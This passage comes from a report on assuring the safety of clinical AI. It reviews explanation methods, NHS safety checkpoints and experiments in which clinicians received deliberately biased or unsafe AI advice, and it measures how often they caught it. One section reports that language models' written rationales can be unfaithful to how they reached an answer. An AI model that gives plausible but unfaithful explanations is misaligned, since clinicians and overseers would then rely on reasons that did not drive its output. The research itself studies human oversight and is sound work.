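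Three of the 15 training patients whose data most worsened the prediction had needed their breathing tube put back in, and the most influential patients of this kind did more harm than good. The team therefore excluded all patients who had needed the tube again. This is weak evidence for a decision that affects the whole model, because it comes from one test patient and overall accuracy hardly changed. The exclusion also removes the patients for whom taking out the tube may have been a mistake. The team could instead have labelled them as not ready to have the tube removed, although tubes are put back in for many reasons.

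The next method ranked the inputs by their average importance. The five most important were sedation level, oxygen concentration, ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians agreed with the ranking, and it matched a published checklist for weaning. The team took this agreement as evidence that the model relied on clinically valid factors.

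However, staff often lighten sedation and change the ventilator mode because they already plan to remove the tube. The ranking would look just as sensible if the model had learned to detect these preparations, much as the first Epic model used antibiotic orders. The team could investigate this by scoring patients before staff made any such change. The ranking also depends on a comparison with an artificial patient who had the lowest recorded value for every input. Few real patients would resemble this one, and a different comparison might have produced a different order.

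Finally, the team used counterfactuals to check whether a small change in the data could reverse a prediction. They examined one patient with a score of 0.93, where a score above 0.5 meant that ventilation should continue. The software found three sets of changes that brought the score below 0.5. All three included a successful trial of breathing without help and a lower setting for the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Each set changed at least five of the 25 inputs, so a single faulty reading would probably not have reversed this prediction. But the search could have missed a smaller change, and the team accepted that one patient was too few to show that the model was robust. They note that engineers can also check some properties of this kind by mathematical proof.

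Each explanation became evidence for a specific claim in a partial safety argument. The main claim was that the model met its safety requirement. Accuracy had its own branch, and the explanations entered lower down:

| Explanation | Claim it supported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training patients | The team's training choices reflected the safety requirement | Evidence for the other training choices, and more than one test patient |
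| Average importance of each input | The model relies on clinically valid factors | Whether it detects recovery or the staff's preparations |
| Counterfactuals | Predictions are robust | Results for more patients |

The last column includes one interpretation, since the team treated the claim about clinical factors as supported.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful but cannot assure safety on their own. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation, and different methods have done best on different tests. An explanation describes how a model behaves without showing that the behaviour is right, so a clinician still has to judge it. The team had not used the model with patients and says that doing so would often require clinical trials as justification. Engineers would have to produce new explanations whenever they changed the model.

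Despite these limits, the exercise gave clinicians a list of the model's most important inputs, from which they could object that it was using the wrong information. They could not have done so from an AUROC of 0.923 alone.

### Five checkpoints for the NHS

In the NHS, the standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to manage clinical risk, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that use it. Neither says how to document the reasoning of a machine-learning model. Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* to add explanations to the existing paperwork at five checkpoints:

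- when staff identify hazards, they add a ranking of the model's inputs to the hazard log;
- during validation, they check explanations of individual cases against clinical reasoning;
- during clinical evaluation, clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations;
- before release, the safety case links the explanations to the remaining risks;
- after launch, staff monitor whether the explanations change over time.

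Gigiu describes a simulated sepsis model whose SHAP values showed that it relied heavily on age and white blood cell count but little on lactate or breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. In the example, this risk goes into the hazard log, developers retrain the model, and new SHAP values show a better balance. Logging the risk is sensible because the original SHAP values point to a specific danger. Using the new values to confirm the fix is weaker, since a better balance does not prove that the model misses fewer patients. To show that, the developers would have to count missed cases before and after retraining. Gigiu also wants explanations to add to performance tests rather than replace them.

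Gigiu had not tried the checkpoints in a live NHS service, and no trial seems to have appeared since. Gigiu suggests piloting them in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses real products to work through regulatory problems. Many NHS organisations would have to create the basic documents first. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports on a national study that found no documented safety assurance for over 10,000 digital tools, 70% of those that organisations had reported.

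### Whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice

Clinicians often say they want explanations. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) considered heat maps essential, and one said the maps increased confidence. Heart clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) liked SHAP charts, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. But a clinician can like an explanation without getting better at rejecting bad advice, and researchers can measure that ability only if they include wrong advice in their studies.

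In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

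Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When clinicians used the biased model, adding heat maps improved their accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may therefore have slightly reduced accuracy, or prevented almost two-thirds of the accuracy loss caused by the model. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would be less accurate than with no AI.

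The maps did contain evidence of bias. In one image that the University of Michigan published, the map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, which reveal a patient's age but lie outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient, who did not have it. To benefit from the map, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what had driven the prediction, realise that bones were irrelevant and discount the advice. The FDA's criterion that professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation assumes that they can do something similar. Staff who used one model for months might learn to spot such patterns, but they would also face much less obvious biases.

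In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues at Imperial College London studied what 19 intensive-care physicians looked at while treating a simulated patient with sepsis. The simulation suite had a mannequin, a monitor and a bedside nurse. Each physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation and could then change the doses. Four explanations appeared beside the recommendation: similar training examples, the difference in Q value between treatments, predicted mortality and the importance of each input. Eye-tracking glasses recorded each fixation, a brief pause of the eyes on one spot.

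Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. That seems too strong, because their averages suggest that the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The study included too few physicians to rule out that unsafe advice makes people look harder at explanations, but it gives little sign that they turn to explanations first when something seems wrong.

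The physicians' opinions of the explanations did not match their behaviour either. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated explanations in general at 3.2 and the training examples at 1.4. Yet they looked at the training examples more than at any other explanation, relative to the size of each panel. A long look could mean interest or confusion, and eye tracking cannot distinguish the two. Still, because the physicians' ratings did not match where they looked, a hospital should not choose an explanation by asking clinicians which one they like.

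More recent work is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) judged only eight of the studies it reviewed, about 16%, to have a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant. The MHRA brought together clinicians, regulators and data scientists to examine explanation methods, and their work included a pilot study of clinicians making diagnoses. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations of individual cases increased trust and accuracy but also raised concern about over-reliance.

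Some studies exclude incorrect AI advice, the condition that matters most for safety. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a benefit but gave participants only correct advice. Similarly, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), which tested lay people rather than clinicians, reports a benefit when the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. In those cases, 88.9% of final answers were correct with explanations and 76.4% without. Explanations that merely made people more likely to follow the AI would produce the same result.

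A good explanation should increase confidence in correct advice and reduce it in wrong advice. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) found signs of this when clinicians used a tool that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the tool was right, average confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. When it was wrong, confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. The margins of error were large. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that explanations often had the desired effect but sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice.

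In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that, unlike a static chart, lets clinicians follow a patient's risk over time and open the data behind each important input. Among 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, it reduced perceived workload and increased confidence, but accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians used the controls more, often to challenge the system, while junior ones relied on it to organise their analysis. Greater confidence without greater accuracy does not make care safer, and it could make care less safe if it discourages junior doctors from asking for a second opinion.

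### Explanations, readable models or proven accuracy

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, that clinicians should not rely on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Experiments since then mostly support them, and the heat maps in the JAMA study are close to what they feared.

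Their objection is weaker against the engineers' use of explanations. Engineers can use a ranking of inputs without trusting it, as long as it suggests something worth testing, such as the first Epic model's use of antibiotic orders.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that because post-hoc explanations are weak, developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. As Jia and colleagues report, she holds that such explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one could replace the model. This argument is strong against explanations of a whole model but weaker against explanations of a single case, since an explanation can be right about one patient without being able to predict the model's output for the next. But a doctor has no easy way of knowing whether the explanation is right for a particular patient.

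The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. In the ventilator study, logistic regression scored almost 0.1 lower than the chosen network, enough to affect many patients. However, the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report on a 2025 meeting, lists among the lessons of earlier work that this trade-off is a myth. When Alattal and colleagues compared models for predicting heart attacks in synthetic patient records, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.90 and a neural network had 0.80. The University of Oxford's *Healthcare AI has a trust problem* describes tests on 2.8 million patient records in which simpler models often matched or beat deep learning.

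These results support using simpler models more than they support using readable ones. Gradient boosting, one of Oxford's successful methods, and the random forest that was the best model for heart attacks (AUROC 0.96) both combine many decision trees, and nobody could work through either at the bedside. Still, the results show that a developer should have to demonstrate an opaque model's advantage on the task in question instead of assuming it.

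The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy should matter more than explanation, since medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. The comparison with lithium rests on this argument. Proven accuracy is a demanding standard, because few devices have been through trials that measured patient outcomes, and the Epic model's results varied between hospitals. Doctors also cannot tell from average accuracy which recommendations are wrong. Explanations have not reliably helped them do so either, so this limitation is a poor reason to prefer explanations to a good trial.

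The best choice probably depends on the tool. A risk score based on a few measurements should be readable unless an opaque version is clearly more accurate. Image-reading tools seldom have a readable alternative, but the Swedish breast-screening trial shows that their developers can meet London's standard. Treatment recommenders like the AI Clinician are the hardest to defend, because they give no readable reason for the dose and have not been proven to improve patient outcomes.

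### Written reasons from language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can read without knowing what a Shapley value is. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, and the explanation is not a record of the calculations that produced the answer. If the model writes the explanation after its diagnosis, the explanation cannot have influenced the diagnosis. If it writes out reasoning steps first, they can affect the diagnosis because they become part of the model's input, but the model may still have used information that the steps leave out.

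In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations help radiologists. They gave 101 radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

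Radiologists who saw the rationale were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone, though the true value of the second difference could plausibly be from 0.3 to 14.2 points. They also received slightly better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its steps and 15 when it did not. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, but this also left less data.

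Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a rationale helps physicians catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the rationale is compared with the ranked list. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. They followed wrong advice in 30.4% of cases with the rationale, and in 25.0% or 30.6% with the diagnosis alone, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. The rationale therefore seems to have avoided the list's harm without making radiologists better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

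Mistakes in the rationale also made little difference to whether radiologists followed a correct diagnosis. They followed it in 90.8% of cases when the rationale was correct and in 94.0% when it contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and ignored the text. In that case they made good decisions but were not using the rationale to check the model.

A medically correct rationale can still be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model recommends against surgery and cites the patient's weak heart. An engineer could test this rationale by giving the model the same case with a healthy heart. If the recommendation stayed the same, the heart was probably not the deciding reason. The engineer could also change something the rationale never mentioned, such as the patient's age, and see whether the recommendation changed.

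Spitzer and colleagues did not run such tests, but they note that other researchers have found language models' explanations unfaithful and therefore of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. Gigiu adds that changing a model's instructions can alter its rationales without any apparent change in accuracy. A safety case should therefore treat a plausible rationale as evidence of how the model works only if developers have results from tests like these for the exact version and instructions that the hospital will use.

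A clinician can still check the facts in a rationale. The MHRA's workshop examined OncoFlow, a cancer tool that uses one model to extract facts from a patient's record and another to match them to treatments, using guidelines and clinical trials. OncoFlow displays this process as a series of steps. A doctor can compare an extracted test result with the original record, or look up the guideline, even if the displayed steps don't match the models' computation. Participants also wanted the display to show which data were missing. This might help with omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

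## Testing whether clinicians catch wrong advice

The hazard log for the sepsis dosing model remains open partly because nobody has tested how often doctors would accept a sudden change in dose. Tests of the model alone measure its error rate, but not how often clinicians would stop those errors.

Testers have to watch clinicians using the model and see what happens when it is wrong. Testing clinicians without it would not help, because advice changes how people judge a case. A nurse who would have recognised a deteriorating patient unaided may overlook the signs after software has rated the patient low-risk. A good model may make too few errors for this kind of test, and feeding bad advice into real care would be unethical, so researchers usually put deliberate errors into simulations or written cases.

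### How a joint test works

The clinician assesses a case and records a decision. The tester then reveals the advice, which is sometimes deliberately wrong, and the clinician records a second decision. If the decision changes, the advice is probably the reason, although a second look at the case can also change a clinician's mind.

Without knowing what a doctor decided before seeing wrong advice, a tester who sees the doctor agree with it cannot tell whether the advice caused the mistake. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an AI assistant displayed suggestions in some of them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations,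 after statistical adjustment, and doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%. The advice accounts for at most the difference of 17 percentage points, and the study was too small to rule out chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

For a diagnosis, testers can calculate two rates from the paired decisions. The first is how often clinicians who were initially wrong adopt correct advice. The second, which matters more for safety, is how often clinicians who were initially right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. A tool can raise average accuracy even when the second rate is low, as long as its advice is usually right.

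For a dose, testers can measure how far the clinician moved towards the advice:

Influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor chooses 0.2 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.6 and settles on 0.3. The influence is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. A doctor who ignored the advice would score 0, and one who adopted it would score 1.

### The Imperial simulation

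*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger experiment that produced the eye-tracking results from Imperial College London. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. They received safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two, for a total of 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The researchers wrote the advice but told the physicians that it came from an AI that had done well on past records and had not yet been tested on current patients. The advice for the first patient was always safe, so that the physicians would start with some trust in the system.

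The physicians chose doses for the next hour before and after seeing the advice. Each time, they also said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. This question distinguishes doses they considered dangerous from doses they merely disagreed with, and it puts them in the position of someone supervising a tool at A3.

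Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes physicians who did not stop the advice but asked for senior help. The higher figure is less reliable because it assumes that a senior colleague would be available and would reject the advice. Physicians had also asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so some of the later requests probably reflected a difficult patient. Unsafe advice still made them ask more often, in 57% of trials compared with 36% after safe advice.

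Junior physicians (less than five years in intensive care) asked for help more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations themselves, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital that relies on juniors to refer doubtful advice to senior colleagues therefore needs one they can reach at any hour, including overnight.

Physicians could also be swayed by a dangerous dose they rejected. Unsafe advice shifted vasopressor prescriptions by 0.08 µg/kg/min on average, compared with 0.01 for safe advice, although fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which is reassuring if one is available.

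Colleagues had less influence. A researcher playing the bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change each physician's mind about stopping one unsafe recommendation. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both juniors, had intended to stop it but then let it through.

The stopping rate is probably higher than a hospital should expect. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already raised, and the researchers accept that this may have made them easier to catch. The physicians had no time pressure and no other patients to look after. One recommendation in three was unsafe, so they had good reason to stay suspicious, and being asked about stopping the machine gave them another reason to look for danger. The task was also slightly unfamiliar, because intensive-care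 doctors usually set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the dose.

### An illustration with 10,000 recommendations

Suppose a dosing tool makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 192 are unsafe, the same rate at which the retrained AI Clinician made flagged decisions on its training records. Suppose too that doctors stop advice as often as they did in the simulation.

| | Unsafe | Safe |
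|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 192 | 9,808 |
| Stopped by the doctor | 159 | 2,844 |
| Let through | 33 | 6,964 |

If requests for senior help also prevent harm, 15 unsafe recommendations get through instead of 33. The uncertainty in the 83% figure alone gives the estimate of 33 a range of 17 to 48.

Of the roughly 3,000 recommendations that doctors stop, only about one in 19 is unsafe. In the simulation, more than half of the stopped recommendations were unsafe, because the researchers had made unsafe advice so common. Stopping safe advice is not always a mistake, since a doctor may prefer another reasonable dose. But it takes time, and patients lose the benefit of the tool when its advice was right.

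Doctors may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If nearly everything they stop turns out to have been harmless, they may stop fewer recommendations, much as nurses come to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that vigilance is especially hard to sustain when a system has performed flawlessly until then. Doctors also have some grounds for trusting an odd dose suggested by a tool that is right 98% of the time, since the tool may have detected something they missed. If the stopping rate fell to 50% for any of these reasons, 96 of the 192 unsafe recommendations would get through.

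The Imperial experiment could not measure this effect, because every physician saw the same proportion of unsafe advice. In a realistic test, with unsafe recommendations appearing at a rate of 1.92%, researchers would need almost 4,000 trials to observe 76 of them. At the planned seven minutes per trial, that would take about 460 hours.

### A real model's errors in complex cases

Wrong advice written by researchers may not resemble the mistakes a model makes. Sivaraman and colleagues avoided this problem by using their own sepsis system, which had done worse in complex cases when they tested it on past records. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar moments in earlier patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died.

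In late 2025 the team gave 228 American critical care physicians written cases based on real, complex patients. Each physician chose treatments for four to six cases, one of them without AI. Five experts who had not seen the AI's output had already rated every possible treatment for each patient, and the team counted a decision as optimal if it had the top rating. The physicians saw one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid.

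Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. They would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed it. This 24.5-point gap does not by itself show that physicians overcame bad advice, because physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. About 15 of the points therefore reflect physicians already being better than the model. The remaining nine, the possible benefit of seeing the advice, were not statistically significant. The other two formats did no better than no AI, at 47.9% for options to consider and 42.9% for options to avoid.

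The physicians' choices suggest that they used the recommendation in two ways. Some adopted it outright. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for those who had not seen it. The increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good, which looks like over-reliance. Others chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluid but changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, the share of these near-matches rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although this could be chance, and they were optimal far more often than treatments further from the advice.

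Sivaraman and colleagues think that disagreeing with the advice made physicians reconsider the case. A few physicians reported this, including one who wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." The explanation is plausible, but the physicians did not record a decision before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them corrected a first impression.

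The system's incorrect warnings against good treatments also reduced the share of physicians choosing them, from 15.5% to 4.1%. A test that counts only how often physicians choose wrongly recommended treatments would miss this kind of error.

The results are hard to compare with Imperial's because a suboptimal decision is not necessarily unsafe. The experts thought at least three of the treatments for each patient were likely to help. The experiment therefore shows more about whether advice improves difficult decisions than about whether doctors would stop a dangerous dose.

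### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers described automation bias in aviation before they documented it in medicine. Pilots with automated aids became less likely to look for other information or think it through. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drugs.

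*Augmentation or erosion* describes the best-known radiology experiment on this question, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly.

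| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice was about as common here as in the Imperial simulation (30% of the later mammograms, compared with 33%), so its frequency cannot explain why the radiologists did so much worse.

Misleading AI advice can worsen nurses' judgement just as sharply. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10. For each patient, they had no AI help, an AI-predicted chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from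 other patients. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100% means that emergencies were rated lower on average than other patients. For example, if someone working alone gives emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 3, a 100% fall would close the 4-point gap, and a 120% fall would leave emergencies rated 0.8 points below the others. The misleading predictions were for cases that participants handled easily on their own, so they had the knowledge to catch the errors but still missed them. The added notes made little difference.

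Most of these participants were undergraduates, so experienced nurses might do better. The experiment is still a good argument against judging a tool by its average effect, because many small gains can outweigh a few severe losses in the average. The researchers recommend testing people and software together on cases where the software performs well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each type of case separately.

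*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether 223 doctors, recruited online, would discover that a system was faulty from what happened to their patients. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After every decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

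In the first experiment, some patients were labelled highly sensitive, but the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points in both groups, from 20% to 70%. Doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the labelled group and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the labelled group and 47.2 for the others.

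Following the labels kept doctors from seeing some of the evidence. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that such patients recovered anyway. But they also left about 19 of the other patients untreated and saw most of them recover, which should have raised doubts about the drug.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the setting was artificial. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, could not examine anyone and had no reason to think the AI was untested, so deferring to it may have been sensible at the start. The doctors' ratings at the end, after they had seen 60 outcomes, are harder to excuse.

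### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's wrong answer usually comes with fluent reasons, which might make it more persuasive than a score alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

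The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is an average over six cases, and both groups had the same advice on three of them. If they did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the others. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from the errors. Later researchers have tried adding warnings to the advice.

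*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians responded to mistakes the model made itself, and recorded their decisions before they saw its advice. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, saw the model's answers and cited sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 of their answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

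In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Citations may therefore make a wrong answer much more persuasive. However, the numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who had begun to doubt their own answer may have judged the citations more generously.

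### What could account for the different results

Whether clinicians catch wrong advice probably depends most on how visible the error is. The London physicians rejected doses that most intensivists would call dangerous, which they could do without knowing the best dose. The radiologists had to choose between similar categories for a mammogram, where a wrong suggestion can look reasonable. The dermatology results fit this pattern, since physicians resisted wrong answers well when the evidence shown with those answers looked weak. Consistent with this, Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists often followed a wrong diagnosis when it topped a ranked list of plausible ones. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that automation bias increases as advice becomes harder to verify.

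Expertise helps clinicians reject wrong advice, but not always. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists graded mammograms correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. In the Imperial simulation, seniority made no clear difference to whether clinicians stopped unsafe advice. Experience should help most when clinicians can judge a case confidently without the tool. Participants in the Spanish experiments could not do this because the disease was invented. The benefit of experience may also fade if months of relying on a tool erode clinicians' skill. The people who gain most from good advice may be the least able to reject bad advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found AI support especially promising for inexperienced clinicians, but participants' accuracy was 62.5% when the AI was right and 40.0% when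 it was wrong.

Having enough time does not ensure that clinicians catch wrong advice either. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, compared with the seven minutes per patient that the Imperial team allowed, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. None of these experiments varied the time available, so they cannot show how much worse clinicians would do on a busy ward. The wording of the task may matter more, because doctors asked "Would you stop this?" are alerted that something may be wrong, unlike those asked for a diagnosis.

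Some deference to wrong advice is also reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and a model in 90%, their errors are independent, and each must answer yes or no. In 100 cases, they would disagree on 34 on average, and the model would be right in 27 of those. A doctor who could not tell which disagreements were the model's mistakes would do best to follow it every time, including when it was wrong. Deference counts as automation bias only when the doctor had good grounds to reject the advice.

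Forming an opinion first might provide that sign, because the doctor can then compare the advice with an independent judgement. The London and dermatology physicians both did this and resisted most wrong advice, but those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources, whether doctors received its advice before or after giving their own opinion.

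Schlicker and colleagues directly tested whether it matters if people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Their 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers told participants the AI was 96% accurate but had it classify 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% of the recordings correctly in successive blocks of ten.

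In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time and would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. In the last block, they were right 58% of the time. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The unaided answers of the people who answered first had not become less accurate, but their confidence in those answers fell before their trust in the AI did, so they may have blamed themselves for the disagreements.

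In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the pictures on the screen as a further clue that something was wrong. Even so, when the experiment ended, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the number rose to 18.

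## Designing the clinician's review

How a hospital sets up the review partly determines whether clinicians catch wrong advice. The hospital can decide when staff see the advice, how long they have to consider it and what happens if they reject it, although it cannot reproduce the calm conditions of the London simulation.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation has to assign to particular people and train them to do. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

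A reviewer needs information that the model lacks. A doctor at the bedside can see swollen legs, while a colleague who reads only the record can just reinterpret the data the model used. The reviewer also needs time, enough skill to judge the case, and the authority to reject the model's recommendation. If accepting a recommended dose takes one click and refusing it takes a phone call to a consultant, a tired junior doctor will probably accept more doses.

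Finally, clinicians must have a safe way to treat the patient without the tool. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports that the software in MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, failed to score 306 of 39,996 examinations. The trial's fallback for such failures was ordinary reading by two radiologists, which works only as long as the hospital keeps enough radiologists to do it.

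### First and second opinions

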